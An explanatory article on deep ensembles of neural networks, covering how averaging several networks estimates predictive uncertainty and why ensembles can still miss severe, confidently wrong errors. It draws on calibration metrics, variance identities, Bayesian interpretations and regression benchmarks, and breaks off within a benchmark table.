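# Deep ensembles: predictive uncertainty from several neural networks, and the severe errors they still miss

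## How a deep ensemble works and what a tail failure is

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task and data from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of their predictions. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of known examples. Since training begins with random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, two runs produce different networks. These networks mostly give similar predictions for inputs that resemble the training examples, but their predictions often differ for other inputs. A deep ensemble uses the size of this difference to measure how uncertain its prediction is.

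*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the parameters instead of one value for each. The conference version came out in 2017, and most later work cites it by that year. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), describes deep ensembles as the field's de facto gold standard. However, a deep ensemble can still assign a very small uncertainty to a prediction that is very wrong.

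### Why one network's confidence can mislead

In regression a network predicts a number, such as tomorrow's flow in a river. In classification it picks one of several classes. An ordinary regression network outputs its number and nothing else, so it gives no hint of how far off it might be. A classifier does a little better. Its last layer produces one score $f_k$ per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

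$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The largest of these is the network's confidence. The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, which happens early, it can reduce its training loss (the quantity that training minimises) only by becoming more confident. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test probabilities got worse.

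In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found, however, that recent image classifiers are underconfident on familiar photographs, while older ones are overconfident and become extremely so as the photographs differ more from the training data. They also tested temperature scaling, a correction that divides all scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. For one recent network, ConvNeXt, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016. For another, EVA, it did worse than no correction when the images were badly corrupted.

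*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 1. ReLU units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in a single region, where the top score's lead over the others grows linearly with $\alpha$. Temperature scaling only slows the rise in confidence. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. In an ensemble of such networks, every member approaches certainty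 as the input grows, so the average stays cautious only if the members favour different classes.

### The 2017 recipe

The first ingredient is the training loss, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues require to be a proper scoring rule. Such a rule scores probabilistic predictions, and the average score is highest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If $q$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $S(p,q)$ the expected score of a prediction $p$, the rule is proper when $S(p,q) \le S(q,q)$, with equality only for $p = q$. The standard loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, already meets this condition, so it needs no change.

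Regression does need one. The usual loss is the mean squared error, which trains a network to predict a mean $\mu(x)$ and tells it nothing about scatter. The recipe adds a second output, a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, treats each observed value as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

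The second term heavily penalizes a small variance where the error is large, and the first mildly penalizes a large variance everywhere. Without the constant, the loss for an error of 4 is about 31 if the predicted variance is 0.25, and about 1.9 if it is 16. The loss therefore strongly favors a large variance where the error is large, but only at the training points. At an unfamiliar input, the variance is an extrapolation like any other output. Gillis and Trappenberg also point out that a larger predicted variance reduces an example's influence on training, so examples that the network fits badly receive a large variance and then have too little influence.

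To create the ensemble's members, the user fixes one architecture, draws $M$ sets of random starting parameters, and trains the $M$ networks independently, each with its own random ordering of the examples. The recommended default is five networks. Every member trains on all the data, unlike in older ensemble methods such as bagging. In bagging, each model trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging gave worse results, and that random starts and shuffling gave enough variety.

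This point still confuses people because many already have several networks from cross-validation, each trained with a different slice of the data held out. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared deep ensembles with ensembles of cross-validation networks on image segmentation, the task of outlining objects in an image. Cross-validation networks disagree partly because they were trained on different examples. The deep ensembles were better calibrated and better at flagging failures, although on some datasets the cross-validation ensembles more closely matched the disagreement among human raters.

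The last ingredient is optional. Adversarial training adds, for each training example, a copy nudged in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is 1% of the range of each input variable. The purpose is to make predictions change smoothly around each example. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it helped on some datasets and was not strictly necessary, and the description of deep ensembles in Gillis and Trappenberg leaves it out.

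An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ training runs, $M$ passes for every prediction, and, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, $M$ complete sets of parameters in storage. The runs can go in parallel, which saves time but no computation. In one comparison in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for such methods, a single network needed 2.17 billion arithmetic operations and a deep ensemble 8.70 billion. A "packed" ensemble, a variant designed to use fewer resources, needed 2.19 billion. Such variants usually share parameters among members, which tends to make the members alike. Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five members.

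### Combining the members: a worked example

For classification the ensemble averages the members' probabilities, class by class:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + \dots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M}$$

For regression the same average gives a mixture of $M$ Gaussian curves. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

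Rearranging the second formula makes it easier to read:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average member variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{spread } V}$$

Suppose five members predict 10.0, 10.4, 9.8, 10.2 and 9.6 for some input, each with a variance of 0.25. Their mean is 10.0. The squared deviations from it are 0, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, so the spread is 0.40/5 = 0.08. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33, and the stated uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is about 0.57.

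If the true value is 10.5, the z-score, which is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, is 0.5/0.57, or about 0.9. That is an ordinary miss. If the true value is 14, the z-score is about 7. A Gaussian puts roughly three outcomes in a trillion that far from the mean, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The single-Gaussian approximation doesn't explain the miss either, because even the member closest to the truth, at 10.4, is 7.2 of its own standard deviations away.

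### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two kinds of ensemble

Within the total variance, the average member variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the outcome that more data of the same kind would not remove. The spread estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and could shrink with more data. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this split is a modelling convention and depends on the inputs chosen. If a model predicts house prices without floor area as an input, the effect of floor area counts as noise, and adding it as an input reduces the aleatoric part.

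Uncertainty in classification can be split in a similar way using entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. For example, if four members all give 50:50 on two classes, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If two members are 99% sure of one class and two are 99% sure of the other, the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.92 of it is epistemic.

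Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separate epistemic uncertainty into variation due to the randomness of training and variation that would arise if the training data had been a different sample. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, so their disagreement measures only the first. To estimate both, Jain and Bates trained further ensembles on randomly reweighted copies of the data, and in their classification tasks the randomness of training was the larger component. That is encouraging, but the theory behind their estimate assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true probabilities exactly. If no setting does, all members can share an error that does not show in the spread of their predictions.

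In regression, "deep ensemble" now refers to two methods, and the difference between them matters a great deal for severe errors. In a full deep ensemble, as in the 2017 recipe, every member predicts a mean and a variance. In a spread-only ensemble, the members are ordinary networks trained on mean squared error, and the uncertainty estimate comes only from their disagreement. The table applies both methods to the five predictions above.

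| | Full deep ensemble | Spread-only ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 90% interval | 9.06 to 10.94 | 9.53 to 10.47 |
| z-score if the truth is 10.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| z-score if the truth is 14 | 7.0 | 14.1 |

The spread-only interval excludes even 10.5, an ordinary value. If outcomes scatter around 10.0 with a variance of 0.25, that "90%" interval will contain only about 65% of them. The members may predict nearly the same mean, but they have no way to represent noise.

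Lakshminarayanan and colleagues knew this and tested it. On a dataset for predicting the release year of songs, 80% intervals from five spread-only networks contained just 20% of the true years, while the full ensemble was well calibrated. Extra members were a poor substitute for a learned variance. On the Boston housing data the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 17.28 with five spread-only networks and 10.61 with ten. A single network that predicted its own variance scored 2.55, and five of those scored 2.41. (The gap was not universal: on a dataset about naval propulsion the two kinds of ensemble scored about the same.)

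Spread-only ensembles are nevertheless still common, and are often also called deep ensembles. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses five networks trained on the mean squared error as its deep-ensemble baseline, and reports that the 90% intervals contained between 34% and 84% of outcomes, depending on the dataset. This is a fair result for spread-only ensembles but only weak evidence about the 2017 method.

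### Measuring uncertainty, and the cases that count as tail failures

A model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches what happens. For a classifier, a share $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ should be correct. For regression, intervals should contain the stated share of outcomes, for example 90% of outcomes for 90% intervals and 50% for 50% intervals. The share that the intervals do contain is called their coverage. A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A weather model that predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

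The usual summary for classifiers is the expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_b$ by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

The result depends on the choice of bins. The maximum calibration error is a stricter measure that keeps only the largest gap. Both measures average the predictions within each bin, so neither can identify a single bad prediction.

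Two proper scoring rules score each prediction separately before averaging. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest, averaged over classes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability, or for regression the probability density, that the model gave to the observed outcome. The Brier score has a maximum, so it limits the penalty for a severe error, while the NLL has no upper limit. Suppose five members give a wrong class probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99 in a problem with two classes. The ensemble averages these to 0.984, which leaves 0.016 for the true class. The Brier score is 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. The NLL is 4.1, and it would be 13.8 if the ensemble had given the true class a probability of one in a million. In the regression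 example, the NLL of the full ensemble is about 0.74 when the true value is 10.5 and about 24.6 when it is 14.

A tail failure is a rare case in which the error is many times the stated uncertainty or, for a classifier, the prediction is wrong with high confidence. The value of 14 and the 0.984 are both examples. No single cut-off defines "many". If the errors followed the stated Gaussian, a z-score would fall beyond 3 in either direction about once in 370 predictions and beyond 5 about once in 1.7 million. A few z-scores beyond 3 are therefore expected in a test of a thousand cases, but even one beyond 5 is suspicious.

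Classification needs more care because a calibrated classifier should still be wrong on about one in a hundred of the predictions it makes with 99% confidence, so a single confident mistake doesn't show that it is miscalibrated. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applies temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for confident mistakes, so that the mistakes it finds are more likely to be systematic errors than effects of badly scaled confidence. Either kind of mistake can do the same damage to someone who acts on the prediction.

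Adding networks to a deep ensemble might remove tail failures, make them rarer, or leave them as they were. The earlier example had five members and a true value of 14. If a sixth network, also with a variance of 0.25, predicts 12.8, the mean moves a little towards the truth, the spread grows, and the z-score drops from 7 to just under 3. The ensemble is still wrong, but its stated uncertainty is now large enough to serve as a warning. If the sixth network instead predicts 10.1, the z-score stays at about 7, and adding a seventh and an eighth like it would not help either. The outcome depends on whether networks that differ only in their random seed make different predictions at the inputs where they are badly wrong.

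## What averaging guarantees and which errors it cannot see

Averaging networks gives two mathematical guarantees, one about probabilities and one about squared error. Both hold at every input, regardless of how the networks were produced. But they compare the ensemble only with its average member, and the gain depends on how much the members differ at that input.

### Two guarantees

Jensen's inequality is a general fact about curves that bend downwards, such as the logarithm: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the probabilities (or densities) that $M$ members give to the observed outcome $y$, this means

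$$\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(y \mid x)\right) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \log p_m(y \mid x).$$

The ensemble's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is never higher than the members' average NLL. The two are equal only if all members give the outcome the same probability.

The ensemble can still do worse than its best member. At a single input it can't do better, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Its NLL there is at most $\log M$ higher than the best member's (1.61 for five members), because that member alone contributes its probability divided by $M$ to the average. Over a whole test set, an ensemble can beat every member, since the network that does best on one input often does badly on another.

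The five classifiers from the previous section assigned probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01 to the true class. The average member's NLL is 4.25, the ensemble's is 4.14 and the best member's is 3.51, so averaging lowers the NLL by about 0.1 relative to the average member. No member gave the true class more than 0.03, so no weighted average of their predictions could either. The important quantity for a classifier is therefore the probability that all members fail together.

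The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. Suppose two members give the true class a probability of 0.55 in a two-class problem, and a third gives it 0.05. Two of the three are right, but the average probability is 0.38, so the ensemble picks the wrong class.

In regression, the inequality applies to the mixture of $M$ Gaussians, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace that mixture with a single Gaussian. The single Gaussian keeps the guarantee if all members predict the same variance, but can lose it if they don't. For example, if two members predict the same mean but variances of 0.01 and 1, and the outcome is exactly at that mean, the members' average NLL without the constant is −1.15 and the mixture's is −1.70, but the single Gaussian, with a variance of 0.505, scores −0.34. The guarantee fails here on an accurate prediction. For large errors, the single Gaussian does better than the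 average member. In the five-network example with a true value of 14, the members' average NLL is 32.4, the mixture's is 27.7 and the single Gaussian's is 24.6.

The guarantee for squared error is an exact equation. Let $e_m = y - \mu_m$ be the error of member $m$ and $e = y - \mu_*$ the error of the ensemble mean. Each member's error is the ensemble's error minus that member's deviation from the mean, $d_m = \mu_m - \mu_*$, so

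$$e_m^2 = e^2 - 2e\,d_m + d_m^2.$$

The deviations sum to zero by construction. Averaging over the members therefore removes the middle term, and the average of $d_m^2$ is the spread $V$. What remains is

$$e^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m^2 - V.$$

This is the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. It holds for any data and any networks. When the true value is 14, the five members' errors are 4.0, 3.6, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.4. Their squares average 16.08, and subtracting the spread of 0.08 gives 16, the square of the ensemble's error of 4.

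### Squared error against stated variance

The problem with a tail failure is the mismatch between the error and the stated uncertainty, though a smaller error is still welcome. A simple measure of that mismatch is the squared error minus the stated variance, which should average zero over many predictions. A positive average means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

A full deep ensemble's stated variance is the average member variance plus the spread. Subtracting it from the squared error gives

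$$e^2 - \sigma_*^2 = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m^2 - V\right) - \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + V\right),$$

and collecting terms,

$$e^2 - \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(e_m^2 - \sigma_m^2\right) - 2V.$$

The spread of the members' predictions counts twice in this identity, because averaging reduces the error and disagreement widens the stated variance. Yang and Yee (2023) proved the identity in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task* to explain why their ensembles were underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2021) had already analysed the same tendency in classifiers.

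The five-network example shows how much the reduction in excess depends on $V$, which is only 0.08 here. The members' squared errors average 16.08 and their variances are all 0.25, so the average member's excess is 15.83. The ensemble's excess is 16 − 0.33 = 15.67. The difference is 0.16, which is twice $V$, as expected. The members' root-mean-square z-score is about 8, and the ensemble's z-score is about 7.

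If the true value is 10.5 instead, the same 0.16 is enough to turn slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence. The average member's excess is 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08, and the ensemble's is 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08. If the true value is 14 and the average member is no more accurate, the excess would reach zero only with a spread of about 7.9. The standard deviation of the members' predictions would be 2.8, ten times what it is in the example.

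Ensembling thus reduces overconfidence where the members disagree and changes almost nothing where they agree. If the members are already well calibrated, combining them produces an underconfident ensemble. If every member's variance matched its own squared error, the bracketed term in the identity would be zero and the ensemble's predicted variance would exceed its squared error by $2V$.

The identity also locates the fault when a full deep ensemble is overconfident. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, restate it in the course of experiments on molecular energies, and point out that the stated variance can be too small only where the members' predicted variances fall short of their own squared errors by more than $2V$. The failure then lies in the variance outputs. This matters because those outputs could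 in principle cover errors that all members share. For a fixed mean prediction, the variance that minimises the training loss is the expected squared error,

$$\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - \mu(x))^2 \mid x\right],$$

and this includes error from every source: noise, lack of data, or a network that cannot represent the true relation. A member that is always wrong by 4 in some region, and has training examples there, should learn a variance of about 16 in that region.

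Tolloso and colleagues explain that a network's errors on the training examples shrink as it fits them, so on new inputs the variance can stay at the scale of the training error while the actual error is much larger. For a spread-only ensemble, $\sigma_m^2$ is zero in the identity, and the ensemble is overconfident wherever the members' average squared error exceeds $2V$. Even ordinary noise in the outcome then counts as an error that all members share, because their predictions are all compared with the same $y$.

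### What more members add

If five networks miss an error, fifty might seem more likely to reveal it. Whether they would depends on how much of the error the networks have in common. Write each member's error at a given input as

$$e_m = b + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $b$ is a bias that is the same for all members and $\varepsilon_m$ is a random part with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Let any two members' random parts have correlation $r$. Assuming equal variances and equal correlations is reasonable here, because all the members come from the same recipe and differ only in their random seed.

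The variance of the averaged error is a sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m\right) = \frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2}{M^2} = r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{M}.$$

As $M$ grows, the last term vanishes and the variance falls to $r s^2$ and no further. The bias $b$ isn't affected. The expected spread follows from the ambiguity decomposition, as the members' expected squared error minus the ensemble's:

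$$\mathbb{E}[V] = (1-r)\,s^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right).$$

It rises towards $(1-r)s^2$ and then stays there. The table gives both quantities for $s^2 = 1$.

| Members | Variance of averaged error, $r = 0$ | Variance of averaged error, $r = 0.5$ | Variance of averaged error, $r = 0.9$ | Expected spread, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
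| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging even unlimited members removes only a tenth of a single member's error variance, and the expected spread among members equals that tenth. At any correlation, five members give 80% of the spread that unlimited members would. This fits practitioners' reports of diminishing returns beyond five members.

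Suppose the networks in the running example share a bias of 4, each predicts a variance of 0.25, and the spread tends to 0.10. With five members, the expected stated variance is 0.33 and the z-score is about 7.0. With a thousand members, the variance is 0.35 and the z-score is about 6.8, and adding more barely changes either. These formulas give averages, so a particular ensemble may happen to contain the one network that predicts 12.8. But if such networks are rare, adding members at random dilutes their influence on the mean as often as it supplies new ones.

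Members trained from independent seeds can still have correlated errors, because the meaning of $r$ depends on what counts as random. If the training set is fixed and only the seeds vary, the members' random parts are independent, $r$ is zero, and everything the networks have in common is part of $b$. If the training set is also random, each new set shifts all members together, which makes their errors correlated. The sum of shared errors is the same in both descriptions. The spread measures only the variation between seeds, which is the part of epistemic uncertainty that Jain and Bates separated from the variation due to the sample of training data. The value of $r$ differs between inputs and between architectures, and can only be found by experiment.

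Yang and Yee provide one test of how stated uncertainty changes with $M$. They trained full deep ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks to predict six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile, using 9,800 results of a simulation program for training, validation and testing. They then looked for the factor by which to multiply each ensemble's stated standard deviation so as to minimise the NLL on the validation data. Averaged over the six coefficients, it was 0.77 for two networks, 0.35 for four, 0.19 for eight and 0.14 for sixteen. By this measure, sixteen networks gave standard deviations about seven times too large. (Yang and Yee's abstract has the trend the wrong way round, as a growing underestimation of uncertainty.)

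Yang and Yee explain the trend with the $2V$ identity, which accounts for its direction but probably not its size. Between two and sixteen members, the expected spread rises from one half to fifteen sixteenths of its limit. That would increase the stated standard deviation by 37% at most, and the ensembles' accuracy hardly differed. Some of the rest might arise because two networks can happen to give nearly the same prediction at an input where both are wrong, and a few such inputs are enough to raise the fitted factor. This would make very small ensembles particularly prone to tail failures, although Yang and Yee did not test it.

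### The Bayesian reading

Many authors regard a deep ensemble as an approximation to Bayesian inference. If they are right, the spread means more than variation between seeds. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the parameters $\theta$, which expresses what is plausible before seeing data, and uses the data $\mathcal{D}$ to turn it into a posterior distribution. The prediction is an average over all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

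$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

This integral can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so every practical method approximates it. The posterior has many separate peaks, called modes, and the usual approximations cover only the area around one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Fort and colleagues (2020) with explaining that deep ensembles do better because networks with different seeds end up in different modes. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) then presented the ensemble average as an approximation to the Bayesian one. An average over several modes may be closer to the full integral than a careful description of one. As evidence, Wilson and Izmailov took a method that fits a Gaussian around a single trained network and applied it to several independently trained networks, which closed much of the gap between that method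 and deep ensembles.

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, show which assumptions make the ensemble formulas a Bayesian approximation. The outcomes must follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance the network can represent. The prior must be a Gaussian centred on zero, which corresponds to adding a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the total training loss. Each fully trained network is then at a local maximum of the posterior. Replacing the posterior with $M$ equally weighted points, one at each of these maxima, turns the integral over the posterior into the ensemble average.

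That last step is crude. A real mode has some width, because parameter settings close to the maximum fit the data almost equally well. Hoffmann and Elster note that ignoring the width can seriously understate the epistemic part of the uncertainty, though it makes little difference to the total when noise dominates. Their correction places a narrow Gaussian with variance $\gamma_m$ around each solution. For a single output, this changes the epistemic variance to

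$$V + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \gamma_m \lVert J_m(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $J_m(x)$ measures how strongly member $m$'s prediction at $x$ responds to small changes in its parameters. They treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain, which makes it possible to calculate $\gamma_m$ after ordinary training. The extra term can be large even where the members agree, so it can reveal some uncertainty that the spread misses.

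Equal weighting is questionable too. A posterior weights each mode by the total probability around it, while an ensemble weights it by how often training ends there, and there is no general reason for the two to match. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of standard Bayesian methods. They credit Wild and colleagues (2023) with a more rigorous link between deep ensembles and Bayesian inference. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) cites the same work for the criticism that an ensemble's distribution differs from the true posterior. The two accounts are compatible, because a mathematical link to Bayesian methods doesn't require the members to be samples from the posterior. Pearce and colleagues (2020) bring ensembles closer to Bayesian inference by pulling each member towards its own random draw from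 the prior during training.

Even the exact posterior wouldn't necessarily help with severe errors, because Bayesian uncertainty is conditional on the model. If no parameter setting reproduces the true relation, more data make the posterior concentrate on the best available approximation, and the predictive variance shrinks even though that approximation is wrong. Samples from that posterior would give similar predictions and share the error.

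Rügamer's results for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units show that uncertainty about parameters need not produce uncertainty about predictions. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function, so every solution has many equivalent copies. If the network has exactly the right number of units and the data are unlimited, the posterior becomes a set of equally weighted points, one for each ordering of the units. The limiting distribution of a deep ensemble has the same form, and here the Bayesian reading is correct. All those points represent the same function, so the predictive variance is zero, which is justified only because the assumptions make that function the true one.

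Giving the network more units than it needs adds another kind of redundancy. A unit with input weight 2 and output weight 3 contributes $6x$ for positive $x$. Two units whose weights are $\sqrt{1/2}$ times as large contribute $3x$ each, and the squares of the weights still sum to 13, so both versions fit the data equally well and have the same penalty. The contribution can be split between the two units in any other proportion with the same result. The posterior therefore fills continuous surfaces, which a handful of trained networks cannot fully represent. This does not harm predictions, because the function is the same everywhere on those surfaces. However, a large distance between two members' parameters is poor evidence that their predictions will differ.

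### Networks with more parameters than data

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, ask what the disagreement among such models measures. They analyse random feature models, which resemble networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the last layer. The prediction of such a model with $D$ hidden units is

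$$h(x) = \frac{\theta_1\,\phi(\omega_1, x) + \dots + \theta_D\,\phi(\omega_D, x)}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

Here $\phi(\omega_i, x)$ is the response of hidden unit $i$ to the input. Its weights $\omega_i$ are random, and only the $\theta_i$ are trained. Because $D$ is larger than the number of training examples $N$, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data perfectly. Training picks the one with the smallest squared norm. Ensemble members share the training set but differ in their random $\omega_i$, much as the members of a deep ensemble differ in their seeds.

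Their main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such models is the same function, input by input, as a single model with infinitely many hidden units. Call that function $h_\infty$. Since the members scatter around $h_\infty$, their variance at an input is

$$\text{Var}\,h(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(x) - h_\infty(x)\right)^2\right].$$

The spread thus estimates how far a typical member is from an infinitely wide model. It does not measure that model's error, $y - h_\infty(x)$, which equals the shared bias $b$ for a fixed training set. If $h_\infty(x)$ is 10 and the true value is 14, adding members or making them wider brings the average closer to 10.

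Dern and colleagues do find a special case in which the spread has a Bayesian meaning. If the features behave like independent Gaussian variables, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}\,h(x) = v(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D - N - 1},$$

where $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ is a constant that measures the complexity of the wide model. The factor $v(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions whose uncertainty typically grows away from the data. In this case the spread is largest where a Bayesian would be least certain, which is what users of deep ensembles hope for.

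The absolute size of the variance depends on the width of the members, because the width affects the denominator. With 100 training examples, the denominator is 99 for 200 hidden units and 999 for 1,100. Widening the members this way cuts the variance to about a tenth without adding any data, while $v(x)$ stays the same. In the limit of infinite width, the members make the same predictions everywhere, including where they are wrong. A spread-only ensemble of such models can therefore rank inputs correctly by uncertainty and still give intervals that are far too narrow.

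For realistic features, even the ranking is unreliable. Under the Gaussian assumption, a hidden unit's response to a new input is independent of its responses to the training inputs once their correlation is removed. But a ReLU unit's responses to enough training inputs determine its weights, and therefore its response to the new input. The ensemble's variance is then no longer proportional to $v(x)$. In a test with six training points and 200 ReLU units, the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's variance had clearly different shapes across the input range.

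The equivalence theorem requires features that rarely take extreme values and are varied enough to fit any set of training outcomes. Close approximations of ReLU units meet the second condition, but ReLU itself does not strictly meet it. The equivalence is exact only without a penalty on the weights, though with a small penalty the difference grows at most in proportion to the penalty's strength. The models also predict no variance, so the theorem applies to spread-only ensembles and does not establish how well a learned variance would cover the shared bias.

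Dern and colleagues accept that random features cannot fully explain real networks, which also train their hidden units. They therefore also trained ordinary networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices and compared large ensembles with a single very wide network. The ensembles' predictions differed substantially from the single network's when the members were too small to fit the data, and were much closer once the members were large enough. This change was less sharp than with random features.

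## Benchmark tests of calibration and unfamiliar data

Only experiments can show how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Most of these experiments use benchmarks, which are public datasets that researchers use to compare methods under the same conditions. Deep ensembles became a standard method because they did well on these tests, both on data like the training data and on data that differed from it.

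### Ten regression datasets

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared full deep ensembles of five networks with two Bayesian approximations, probabilistic backpropagation and Monte Carlo dropout (MC-dropout). Probabilistic backpropagation learns a distribution over each parameter during training. MC-dropout is simpler and builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units at each step. MC-dropout also does this at prediction time, and it averages the slightly different predictions that one trained network gives over several passes.

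The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, and for most datasets the test covered 20 splits into training and test data. The scores for the two rival methods came from their own papers, which used the same set-up. The table compares the ensemble with MC-dropout, the stronger rival on most datasets. Lower is better in every column. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

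| Dataset | NLL, MC-dropout | NLL, ensemble | Root mean squared error, MC-dropout | Root mean squared error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.95 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.63 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.79 | 4.02 | 4.11 |
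| Protein | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Song release year | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.85 | 8.89 |

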